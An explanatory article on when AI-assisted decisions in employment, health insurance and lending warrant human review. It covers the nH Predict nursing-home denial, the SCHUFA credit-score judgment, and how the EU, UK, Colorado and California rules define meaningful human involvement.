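# Human oversight of AI decisions in employment, healthcare and lending: which decisions warrant review

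## What does it mean for a human to oversee an automated decision?

Human oversight of an automated decision is any arrangement that lets people check, change or stop what a computer system decides or recommends. Employers use such systems to rank job applicants, health insurers to estimate how much care a patient needs, hospitals to read scans, and lenders to decide who gets credit. Some systems learn statistical patterns from past cases, and others apply rules that a person wrote. The output is often a number, such as a score or a predicted date, which a person or another program turns into a yes or a no. A decision is solely automated when no human had a meaningful part in that step, even if someone clicked to confirm it.

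Definitions of oversight differ mostly in scope. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the EDPS, the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, defines it as requiring at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. This definition focuses on the period before an output takes effect. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also includes people who study a system's behaviour over days or weeks and those who enforce legal duties, and it measures oversight by whether harm becomes rarer and less severe. The wider definition suits hiring, insurance and lending better, because some problems in those areas can't be detected from a single file.

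### Three decisions from input to outcome

Since 2023, Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, has used a model that compares the text of an applicant's CV with a job advertisement and produces a matching score. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) describes the model in detail. Jobindex uses the scores to list people its recruiters may contact, and the recruiters can ignore the list. An employer could instead set a cut-off score and reject everyone below it. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gathered evidence from more than 30 employers for *Recruitment rewired* and concluded that many employers who automate recruitment likely rely on solely automated decisions. The employers volunteered, so they are not a representative sample of the market. According to *When the computer says no*, a summary by the law firm Blake Morgan, many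 of them thought the software only supported human decisions, when human involvement was in fact minimal, particularly in shortlisting.

The insurance case happened to Frances Walter, an 85-year-old in a Wisconsin nursing home with a shattered shoulder. She was covered by a Medicare Advantage plan, the privately run alternative to US public insurance for older people, and her insurer had hired a contractor, NaviHealth, to manage nursing-home care. NaviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, estimates a patient's length of stay from similar people in a database of 6 million patients, matched on details such as diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function. Its estimate for Walter was 16.6 days, and on day 17 the insurer stopped paying. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news outlet STAT, found that a NaviHealth medical director had cited the estimate two days before the denial,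 while Walter's medical notes showed that she could not dress herself or push a walker without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and concluded that the insurer owed her thousands of dollars. NaviHealth told the reporters that it uses the tool only as a guide to the care a patient may need, not to make coverage determinations.

Lending is the simplest of the three cases. When a person applies for credit, the lender obtains a record of their past borrowing and repayment. A model uses that record to score their chance of default, and the lender refuses anyone whose score misses its cut-off. When one company computes the score and another sends the refusal, it is not obvious which of them made the decision. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) notes that the EU's highest court, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA,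 held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision.

### Where a person can stand

In each case there are at least five places to put a human.

| Position | CV score | Predicted length of stay | Credit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the rule | A hiring manager picks the criteria and the cut-off | A medical director decides how much weight the estimate may carry | A credit committee fixes the cut-off |
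| Review before the decision takes effect (prior review) | A recruiter reads the low-scoring CVs before rejections go out | A physician reads the notes before payment stops | A loan officer checks refusals before the letters go out |
| Monitoring many decisions at once | An analyst compares shortlisting rates for men and women | An analyst compares denial rates between contractors | A risk team tracks refusals by group |
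| Review on request | The applicant asks for a person to look again | The patient appeals | The applicant asks the lender to reconsider |
| Auditing a sample afterwards | A second recruiter rereads old rejections | An outside doctor rereads closed files | A checker compares old refusals with the documents |

Prior review comes in two forms that look alike on an organisation chart. Baum and Laux call a person a gate if no decision can be issued without that person's contribution, and a switch if the decision goes through by default but the person can stop or change it. A physician who must sign every denial is a gate, while one who has a day to veto denials before they go out automatically is a switch. When the second physician is busy, the denials go out anyway. Baum and Laux point out that a well-known scale of automation levels treats this difference as just another small step. At level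 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts.

A human gate guarantees very little, though, because a mandatory signature counts as one even if the person signs routinely. The NaviHealth process that ended Walter's cover had a human gate, since a physician made the final decision after case managers ran the algorithm and recommended either more care or a denial. In the EDPS's view, a process becomes equivalent to an automated one if the reviewer accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it (automation bias).

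The timing of oversight matters as much as the overseer's position. People who set the rule act before any case arrives. Those who monitor or audit act after decisions are made, so they change only later ones. An audit that led NaviHealth to correct its estimates would have helped later patients but not Walter. An appeal can change the individual decision, but only after the harm has begun. Walter spent her life savings while appealing. Medicare's appeal process has five stages. The first goes back to the insurer, the second to an outside review organisation, and a later one to a judge.

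High volumes discourage organisations from reviewing every file. Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly 53 million decisions in 2024 on whether to approve care in advance, with or without an algorithm, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*, an analysis by the US health policy organisation KFF. Organisations can handle such numbers by supervising aggregate results, but this reveals harm to individuals late, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The paper proposes layering forms of oversight, with case-by-case approval reserved for high-value decisions and those affecting vulnerable people. EDPS (2026) also ties the degree of oversight to the level of risk.

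### Counting what a reviewer catches and spoils

An output is wrong if it fails the standard the decision should meet. That standard may be the facts of the case, the rule that governs it or, for a prediction, what actually happens. An override is a human decision that differs from the system's output, whether rightly or wrongly.

| | Output was wrong | Output was right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
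| Reviewer changed it | 30 | 19 | 49 |
| Reviewer let it stand | 20 | 931 | 951 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The reviewer corrects 30 of the 50 wrong outputs, a detection rate of 60%, and wrongly changes 19 of the 950 right outputs, a false override rate of 2%. Review therefore reduces the number of errors from 50 to 39, made up of the 20 that the reviewer missed and the 19 that the reviewer introduced. This is a net reduction of 11 errors, or 22%, so an organisation that reported only the 30 corrections would overstate the benefit almost threefold.

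Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, the standard psychological model for picking out a faint signal from noise, and the arithmetic has a consequence familiar from that field. The same reviewer can do harm if the system is good enough. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false override rate. Review reduces the number of errors only if

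*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

With *d* at 60% and *f* at 2%, review breaks even when about 3.2% of the system's outputs are wrong. If the system improved until only 10 outputs in 1,000 were wrong, and the reviewer's two rates stayed the same, the reviewer would correct 6 errors and introduce about 20 new ones, raising the total from 10 to about 24.

This count weights all errors equally, but they are seldom equally bad. If the 1,000 outputs are all recommendations to stop paying for nursing care, the 30 corrections restore care to people who need it, and the 19 false overrides make the insurer pay for days of care it did not owe. Many people would accept that exchange even if there were 19 corrections and 30 false overrides.

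### Why "wrong" is hard to establish

The figures in the table depend on someone knowing which 50 outputs were wrong. But an employer never sees how a rejected applicant would have done the job, and a lender never sees whether a refused borrower would have repaid the loan. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which cases have a recorded outcome, or label, to test the prediction against.

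The visible errors are therefore mostly mistaken acceptances. A lender's records show the loans that went bad, but not which rejected applicants would have repaid. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) summarises research finding that evaluations of lending algorithms on approved applicants systematically misstate both accuracy and fairness for applicants as a whole. In hiring, *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) had demographic data on every applicant but measures of quality only for those the firm interviewed, so it had no results for people whom its algorithm picked and the firm had passed over. Jobindex does not learn whether employers hired even the candidates whom recruiters chose. It relies on the candidates' own reactions to the job suggestions, but about 71% of the 1.35 million candidates contacted in Kaya and Bogers' data never replied.

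Finding out whether a human reviewer beats the model is harder still. A loan officer may have noticed something in conversation that isn't in any database. Repayment by the applicants the officer approved therefore reveals little about whether those the officer refused would have repaid, even when the two groups look identical on paper. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) analyzes this statistical problem. For some ways of scoring errors, the data narrow the answer only to a range. To get a single figure, the analyst has to assume that, among applicants with the same recorded details, approval was unrelated to whether they would repay, and that every type of applicant had some chance of approval. The first assumption in effect treats the officer's extra information as worthless, which is a problem when the analysis is meant to measure its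 value.

Medicine is partly different. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) separates outcomes that exist but stay hidden from outcomes that occur only if someone is accepted. A tumour that a radiologist overlooked still exists and may show up later in symptoms or on another scan, whereas a loan that nobody granted has no repayment to observe. Even so, a patient who is never tested has no test result, and *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists diagnosis and laboratory testing among the fields with this problem.

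An insurance denial can be checked later, because a judge can apply the coverage rule to old medical notes, but usually someone has to appeal first. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities at 19 insurers in June 2024. The insurers denied 12% of requests. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials. Out of 1,000 requests, that makes 120 denials, about 22 appeals and about 21 reversals, leaving about 98 denials that nobody contested. Even if every reversed denial was wrong and every denial upheld on appeal was right, the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 17% to 99%, depending on how many of the uncontested ones were wrong.

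People regularly mistake the reversal rate for the error rate. A lawsuit over nH Predict is the source of a widely repeated "90% error rate". *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, published in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, traces that figure to the share of challenged denials that were reversed. According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

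### Three kinds of error

Some outputs are wrong because the underlying data are wrong. A credit file may include a debt that belongs to someone with the same name, or software may misread the dates on a CV and find an employment gap that never existed. A document can settle such a case without any need to wait for a later outcome, and the person concerned is often the first who could spot the mistake. Review on request therefore suits these errors well, provided that the person learns what went into the decision. Christine Huberty, a lawyer who represents Medicare patients in Wisconsin, told Ross and Herman that her clients never receive the algorithm's report and that she often finds it only after filing a legal complaint. NaviHealth said that it routinely shares the findings, if not the report itself.

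In other cases every entry is correct and the prediction is still poor. nH Predict projects a patient's stay from what happened to similar patients, so someone sicker than the average of that group can lose cover too early. A reviewer can improve on the prediction by using relevant information the model lacks, which the nursing notes on Walter's pain might have provided. But one bad outcome proves little by itself. If a model gives a borrower a 5% chance of default and the borrower defaults, the model may still be sound. A reviewer with only one file cannot check whether about 5 in 100 such borrowers default.

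An unfair pattern shows only across many cases, so a recruiter who reads one CV at a time, however carefully, cannot see it. Say a system shortlists 30 of every 100 men who apply and 21 of every 100 women. Each rejection may look defensible, but the women's rate is 70% of the men's, below the 80% that US employment guidelines offer as a rule of thumb. Kaya and Bogers use that threshold purely for illustration, and they compare men and women with relevant qualifications, since a raw gap may partly reflect who applied. Comparing acceptance rates requires no data on outcomes, so it avoids the problem of selective labels, where outcomes are known only for the people accepted. Comparing how often the system misjudges each group does require outcomes, and an analyst who measures that only among accepted people will miss any disparity among the rejected. In the ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline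 the hiring process with the right safeguards* (2026), the regulator asks employers to test regularly for biased outputs and to consider monthly bias reviews.

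## Which decisions do general laws single out for human review?

Under most general laws on automated decisions, whether a person can have a human review their case depends on how much the decision matters to them and how much a machine contributed to it. These laws don't cover film recommendations, because little is at stake, or loan decisions that an officer makes from paper files alone, because no machine took part.

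Legislators largely agree on which decisions are serious enough to regulate. EU and UK data protection law requires a legal effect on the person or an effect of similar weight, while Colorado and California list fields such as employment, lending and healthcare. Refusing someone a job or a loan counts as a significant decision under either approach. Legislators disagree on how much the software must contribute to the decision. EU and UK data protection law and California's regulations apply only if no human had a meaningful part in it. Colorado's statute can apply even when a human made the final choice, provided that the software's output affected it. Coverage under the EU's AI Act depends mainly on what a system is for.

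### The GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a significant decision "based solely on automated processing". The preamble's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. The EU's Court of Justice reads the article as a ban that applies even if nobody objects, though the wording suggests a right that a person has to invoke.

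The ban in Article 22 has three exceptions. An organisation may make a decision by machine alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 does not apply to decisions made after meaningful human review.

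Both "necessary" and "solely" are open to interpretation. In 2018 guidance, the EU's data protection authorities gave the example that automatic sifting may be necessary for an employer with tens of thousands of applications to produce a shortlist at all. Under the same guidance, a decision still counts as solely automated if an employee routinely applies the machine's output without any real influence on the result.

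In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), a German bank refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after the credit bureau SCHUFA gave it a poor score for her. OQ asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA explained its scoring in general terms but kept the weights secret, and it argued that its customers made the decisions. If the court had accepted this argument, OQ would have had a gap in her legal protection, because the bank didn't know how the score was calculated and SCHUFA, which did, would not have counted as making a decision.

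In December 2023 the court held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. The score may therefore count as the decision even if a bank employee signs the refusal.

The court did not say how strongly a bank must rely on a score to qualify. Refusing low scorers in almost all cases is enough, but it is less clear whether a bank that still lends to half of them qualifies. It is also unclear how far the reasoning extends to an employer that builds and uses its own ranking, because the gap that worried the court came from splitting the work between two companies.

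In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to state when solely automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. Under the new wording, such a decision could be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would settle much of the argument about what "necessary" means in favour of employers and lenders. The European Parliament and the Council must agree to the change, and the existing article applies until an amended one takes effect.

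### The UK's reversed default

The UK inherited Article 22 from the EU, but on 5 February 2026 it replaced the article with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR. An organisation no longer needs to qualify for an exception to make most significant decisions by machine alone, as long as it provides safeguards.

Article 22A calls a decision solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. One factor in judging this is how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Article 22B keeps tighter limits for sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin. An organisation that relies on such data needs either the person's explicit consent or a contractual or legal basis together with a substantial public interest. As safeguards, Article 22C requires the organisation to tell people about the decision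 and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

The change lets an ordinary UK employer reject applicants without involving a person first, but the employer needs a working way for applicants who ask to reach a person afterwards. An employer that wrongly believes its recruiters make these decisions will not have set one up. The ICO's evidence on recruitment suggests that many employers are in this position.

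### The EU's list of high-risk systems

The AI Act attaches its duties to systems, so whether it applies doesn't depend on who made a particular decision. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III include software that filters job applications, evaluates candidates, or informs promotion or dismissal. They also include software that assesses people's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud, and software for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. Many AI medical devices qualify as high-risk through product safety law instead.

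It is less clear whether Annex III covers a tool like nH Predict, which estimates when a private insurer should stop paying for a nursing home. Annex III covers systems that decide on behalf of a public authority whether someone qualifies for healthcare services, as well as systems for insurance risk assessment and pricing. The insurer's estimate is not made for a public authority, and it does not appear to be risk assessment or pricing.

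A listed use is not high-risk if the system poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The act lists four situations in which this can apply: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a human has already finished, looks for departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing the human's assessment, or does a preparatory task for an assessment. However, a listed system is always high-risk if it profiles people. Software that ranks applicants by their predicted fit for a job is therefore high-risk, even if ranking CVs for a manager seems preparatory. Converting CVs into a common file format probably doesn't involve profiling.

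The act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, and organisations that use the systems must assign competent people to do so. It also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but not a right to have a human decide again, so a rejected applicant in the EU still depends on Article 22 for that. The duties for the Annex III list were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027.

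### Colorado's test of influence

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but repealed it before it took effect. The governor signed its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, on 14 May 2026, and it applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law replaces the old requirements for risk management and impact assessments with notices and individual rights.

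Colorado's statute covers automated decision-making technology that "materially influences" a decision about someone's access to, or terms for, a job, a loan, housing, insurance, healthcare, education or essential public services. To meet that test, the technology's output must be more than a trivial (de minimis) factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) notes that having a human review every output does not by itself exempt an employer's process from the law.

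The law excludes software that only summarises, organises or translates information for a human, as well as routine scheduling, advertising and fraud prevention. It therefore covers a program that sorts CVs by fit but not one that only summarises them, although a summary that omits an applicant's most relevant job could do just as much harm.

Other exclusions depend on the organisation and remove most of healthcare. The Colorado General Assembly exempted organisations covered by HIPAA (the federal health privacy law) and their contractors, except in employment decisions. HIPAA covers health insurers, so the statute would generally give a patient in Frances Walter's position no right to human review, although it names both insurance and healthcare as fields it covers. Insurers subject to Colorado's insurance rules on algorithms also count as compliant with the statute in their insurance business,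 and medical devices under federal oversight are exempt.

Where the law applies, review comes after an adverse decision, and only if the person asks. The organisation must explain the software's role within 30 days of the decision. The person can then seek correction of inaccurate personal data. They can also seek "meaningful human review and reconsideration", but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The right to correction does not cover opinions, predictions or scores. If the software extracted the information in a CV correctly but assessed the applicant badly, human review is therefore the applicant's only remedy in the statute, and the employer may be able to refuse it.

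### The argument over Colorado's rules

The statute left the attorney general to clarify what counts as trivial influence and when review is commercially reasonable. On 11 August 2026, Colorado's Department of Law published draft rules with two definitions of a de minimis factor. According to Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm, the stricter definition would cover only a "trifling, trivial, or incidental" factor. A factor would not qualify just because others mattered more. The department later chose the other standard, which refers to factors that play a "significantly larger role". Crenshaw (2026) welcomed that choice in a submission for the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation.

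That choice came in an interim draft of 6 October. The draft also presumes material influence if the software ranks, scores or classifies a person, the decision-maker sees the output, and the decision is consistent with it, according to a legal analysis published by Mondaq (2026). The organisation can rebut the presumption with evidence, for example that the decision-maker independently analysed substantial primary evidence and had the authority and expertise to reach another result. Instructions telling staff to treat the output as authoritative would count against the organisation. National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) reports an example from the draft in which a tool scores candidates for promotion, and the presumption applies even if the manager also interviews everyone and reads their files.

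Crenshaw objected that the presumption treats agreement as proof of influence. It also covers a trained reviewer who independently reaches the same answer as the software, so the rule "penalizes accuracy". Arithmetic supports part of this objection. Suppose a tool and a manager independently reject 80 of 100 applicants each. On average, 64 of the manager's 80 rejections would still match the tool's, so agreement on a rejection is weak evidence of influence when most applicants are rejected.

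But a rejected applicant cannot see whether the manager opened the CV, while the employer can keep a record of it, which is a good reason to make the employer produce the evidence. An employer could also avoid much of the problem by having managers reach a view before they see the ranking. Witnesses at the rulemaking hearing on 26 October disagreed about this situation, in which the output and an independent review produce the same result, according to Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026).

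Other business objections concerned scope and cost. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, complained that Colorado's threshold is much lower than California's. SIFMA (2026), which represents the securities industry, asked that businesses be allowed to refuse review of high-volume decisions, such as rejected job or credit card applications, if the notice states the criteria behind the denial. Such a notice would help applicants spot incorrect data but would do little to protect them from a poor prediction.

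The cost argument also depends on how many people ask for review, not on how many the software rejects. If people asked for review as often as they appealed in the federal inspector's data on nursing-home admissions, 1,000 rejections would lead to 180 reviews. Job applicants may ask for review at a quite different rate.

Consumer groups thought the draft was too weak. EPIC, a US privacy organisation, filed comments with two other groups, and its counsel Kara Williams testified that many of the draft rules would let organisations continue to avoid responsibility. The words "commercially reasonable" could allow this, because a company has an interest in finding review too expensive. The October draft tried to limit that judgment with a list of factors, which according to Mondaq include the size of the harm, whether it is reversible, the evidence available, the company's size and the extra cost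 of the review. The draft presumes that review is reasonable if the decision severely and irreversibly denies someone a basic need such as food or shelter, which a job rejection would seldom do.

Even a successful request for review may come too late for a job applicant, because the employer may well have filled the post by then. The draft gives the employer 30 days to explain the rejection and, once the applicant asks for review, another 45 days to complete it.

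### Adopted rules and a blocked enforcer

The Department of Law adopted the rules on 19 November 2026. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that they require a company to give specific evidence if it refuses review as commercially unreasonable. They also count loan servicing and debt collection as financial services, so the law can cover decisions that lenders make long after granting a loan. The department could still revise the October draft before adopting it, so employers should check the adopted text before relying on the draft's presumption.

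Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), published on 27 November, lists what remained after the rules were adopted: the attorney general had to issue a formal opinion, the department had to file the rules with the secretary of state, and the rules would become final 20 days after publication.

A lawsuit over the 2024 law by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, may matter more than the remaining paperwork. The US government has joined the case on xAI's side. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026), dated 27 April, bars the attorney general from acting on violations of that law or its replacement that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's coming request for a preliminary injunction. If the court denied the request on 1 March 2027, for example, the attorney general could pursue only violations after 15 March, and companies that ignored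 the law in January would escape enforcement entirely. The statute lets only the attorney general enforce these rights, so a job applicant refused a review in January would have no remedy under it.

The order gives xAI 28 days from the final adoption of the rules to file its request. Counted from 19 November, that period ends on 17 December. Davis Wright Tremaine had earlier put the deadline at 11 June, counting from the new statute instead of the rulemaking. In late November, Moore & Van Allen still wrote that xAI might or might not file. The order does not specify what happens to the bar on enforcement if xAI never files.

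### California's choice between an opt-out and an appeal

California's rules on automated decisions under its consumer privacy act also take effect on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) compares them with Colorado's law in *A view from DC*. California's rules apply only to businesses that meet one of three conditions: annual revenue above roughly $28 million, personal information on at least 100,000 consumers or households, or more than half of revenue from selling or sharing such information. Colorado's law has no such size limit and also covers nonprofits.

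California's rules cover a system only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Human involvement requires a person who can interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A business that meets all three conditions is outside these rules, even if the output strongly influenced that person. The list of significant decisions covers finance, housing, education, employment and healthcare, but not insurance as a separate field.

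A business covered by the rules must normally let people opt out of the automated decision and offer them another process. Instead of an opt-out, it can offer an appeal to a human with the power to overturn the result. An opt-out can prevent a wrong rejection, but people must choose it before they know whether the automated decision would have helped or harmed them, whereas they can wait for the result before deciding whether to appeal.

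Many hiring decisions could be exempt from this requirement. Zweifel-Keegan explains that a business need not offer either route if it uses the system solely to assess someone's ability to do the job when deciding whether to hire them, and the system works for that purpose without unlawfully discriminating. The selective labels problem makes it hard to check whether the system works.

### One ranking under every test

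Suppose 200 people apply for a job at a company large enough to be covered by California's rules. Software from an outside vendor ranks them by predicted fit. The manager looks over the ranking, opens none of the CVs, invites the top 20 and rejects the rest. The applicant in 140th place asks for a human review. The table compares this case with one in which the manager reads all 200 CVs closely and can also consult the ranking.

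| Test | Does the law reach the glance? | What can the applicant get? | Does it still apply after a close reading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Yes, if the glance had no real influence | Human intervention and a chance to contest, where the contract or consent exception applies | No, if the manager truly decided |
| SCHUFA judgment | Probably, since the manager drew strongly on the vendor's ranking | The same rights, possibly against the vendor too | Only if the manager still drew strongly on it |
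| UK Articles 22A to 22D | Yes, if the glance was not meaningful involvement | Information, human intervention and a chance to contest | No |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Yes, since the system profiles candidates | An explanation, but no new human decision | Yes |
| Colorado statute | Yes, since the ranking decided who got through | Data correction, and human review if commercially reasonable | Yes, if the ranking remained more than a trivial factor |
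| Colorado's October draft | Presumably, since the rejection matches the ranking | The same as under the statute | Presumably, unless the employer proves independent judgment |
| California's regulations | Yes, since a glance is not analysis | An opt-out or an appeal, unless the hiring exception applies | No |

Every test probably covers a decision that a person only glanced at, so the laws differ mainly in what they give the applicant. The same applicant could demand human review in the UK, might be told in Colorado that review costs too much, and might have no right to an appeal in California because the system only assessed ability to do the job.

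The laws differ on what happens après the manager's close reading. It takes the employer outside the UK and California rules, and usually outside Article 22, so the applicant loses the right to a second look. That makes sense if the manager's review was good, but the applicant has no way to know whether it was. In Colorado the applicant can keep the right even after the manager's reading, so a careful employer may still owe a second review.

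Most of these tests also treat human involvement as all or nothing, though it comes in degrees. An older Colorado law, the state's privacy act, uses three levels. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, people can opt out of certain profiling if the processing is solely automated or merely "human reviewed", but a company may refuse the opt-out if a human was properly "involved". The manager's glance would fit the middle level, but the act does not cover people as job applicants.

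More realistically, a manager would read the top 20 CVs carefully and never open the other 180. The employer could then accurately describe the process as human-led only for the applicants it invited or seriously considered. Nearly everyone else would have been rejected without a person reading their CV.

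## What must a reviewer be able to do for the review to count?

A human review counts in law only if the reviewer could really have reached a different result. Under similar rules in Europe and the United States, the reviewer needs authority to change the result, access to the facts behind the score, and the ability to interpret the score. The reviewer also needs enough time and must be free from pressure to agree with the system, although most of the rules barely mention either.

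The rules on automated decisions in the EU, the UK and California generally do not cover a decision that meets these conditions, so organisations there benefit from claiming that their staff were involved. Colorado applies the conditions to the review that a person requests after the decision.

### How the rules describe the reviewer

The model for later requirements is the EU data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines on Article 22, which warned organisations against fabricating human involvement and asked for a reviewer with the "authority and competence to change the decision". The UK regulator, the ICO, gives more detail in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, draft guidance dated 31 March 2026. For the American rules, the table uses law firms' summaries, Thompson Coburn's *California's ADMT rules under the CCPA* for California and Duane Morris (2026) for Colorado's statute.

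| Condition | EU guidelines | UK draft guidance | California regulations | Colorado statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | To change the decision | To alter the decision, with discretion | To make or change the decision | To approve, modify or override it |
| Facts | All the relevant data | The data and factors behind the decision | The output and any other relevant information | Relevant, available primary evidence |
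| Interpretation | Competence | Training in the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks | Knowing how to interpret and use the output | Training, and information on the output's purpose, limits and main factors |
| Time | No minimum | No minimum, but before the decision applies | No minimum | No minimum |
| Freedom from pressure | Not explicit | Not explicit | Not explicit | Must not default to the output |

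The differences over facts matter most to the person affected. A reviewer can check everything the system used and still miss a mistake if an entry is wrong or nobody entered the decisive fact. In one ICO example, an HR manager reviews data from an automated clocking-in system before warning an employee about lateness, and the ICO treats this as meaningful involvement. But if the clock misread the employee's card, the manager would review the same false record the software used. Colorado's phrase "primary evidence" suggests that the reviewer should look further, perhaps by checking the shift rota or asking a colleague who was there.

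The ICO is stricter about coverage. Its draft expects a human to meet the criteria for every decision about a person, so spot checks don't count as human involvement in the decisions that nobody checked. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement in its decisions either.

The UK wording may still change. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and a statutory code of practice is due to follow (Leiu, *Automated decision-making*, 2026). Edwin Coe, another law firm, expected the final guidance later in 2026 (*AI and recruitment*), so organisations should check whether it has replaced the draft. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently, which gives the regulator a reason to want clearer rules.

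### Colorado's draft procedures

The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) went furthest in turning these conditions into a procedure. It required a reviewer who had not made the original decision and, whenever feasible, did not work under the person who had. It also barred senior managers from steering the reviewer and required the employer to protect the reviewer from retaliation.

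The draft also made the kind of review depend on what might have gone wrong. In one example, software rates a tenant as unlikely to pay rent, partly because of past violations of the rental agreement. The tenant has evidence that investigators cleared her of some of them. Running the software again would not help because it would still lack that evidence, so the reviewer has to read the evidence.

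In another example in the draft, the reviewer has to do much less. A shop's software refuses a customer a store credit card, and the customer requests a review. The reviewer checks that the software worked properly, sees that the customer's credit score was below the threshold, and confirms the refusal without looking at the evidence behind the score. This review would catch a software fault but would miss someone else's debt wrongly recorded as the customer's. The customer would have to find that error and use the separate right to correct personal data.

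Under the August draft, the organisation had to acknowledge a request for review within 10 days and, where possible, suspend the adverse decision during the 45 days allowed. Suspension would help a tenant whose lease is about to end more than a job applicant. The reply had to give reasons specific to the evidence, not a general account of how the software works.

The October draft kept both deadlines, according to Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). It also allowed outside reviewers, but only if their contract shielded individual decisions from the company's influence. That condition is necessary because an outside firm may want its contract renewed. Automated decision-making tools still could not perform the review, though other software could summarise or organise the file. But a reviewer who reads only the summary has not considered the primary evidence. The adopted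 text may differ from both drafts.

### How the AI Act divides the work

The EU's AI Act splits responsibility for oversight between the company that provides a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it, called the deployer. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system.

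The provider can build safeguards into the product or specify measures for the deployer to take. A vendor of CV-ranking software might add a screen that explains each score and a button that reinstates an applicant. It might also instruct employers to have a recruiter read certain CVs in full.

Article 26 requires an employer that deploys a system to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The employer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Those logs may later help show whether a recruiter opened an applicant's CV.

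The act requires oversight measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context, but does not define how effective oversight must be. It sets no detection rate and no limit on files per reviewer. In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) criticise the act for not specifying how organisations should arrange oversight or how long it should last. They also warn that explanations and transparency can encourage people to rely too heavily on a system.

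As a result, the vendor could supply a working override button and the employer could appoint a trained recruiter who has no time to use it. The act doesn't say that "necessary support" includes time, but reading it that way is the best textual argument against this arrangement.

The division also depends on information reaching the deployer. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff on a recruitment system built around another company's general-purpose model. They found that the maker of such a system may struggle to get the technical information it needs from the model's developer. The employer using the system may then be unable to oversee it properly, however competent its recruiters are.

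### What a Dutch court asked of Uber

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by drivers against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. It argued that its software only flagged suspicious activity and that a specialist team then investigated and made the decision. A lower court had accepted this argument in 2021.

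The appeal court held that Uber had not shown that its employees' involvement was much more than symbolic. Among other things, Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge those employees had. A review team and a description of the process were therefore not enough to take the deactivations outside Article 22.

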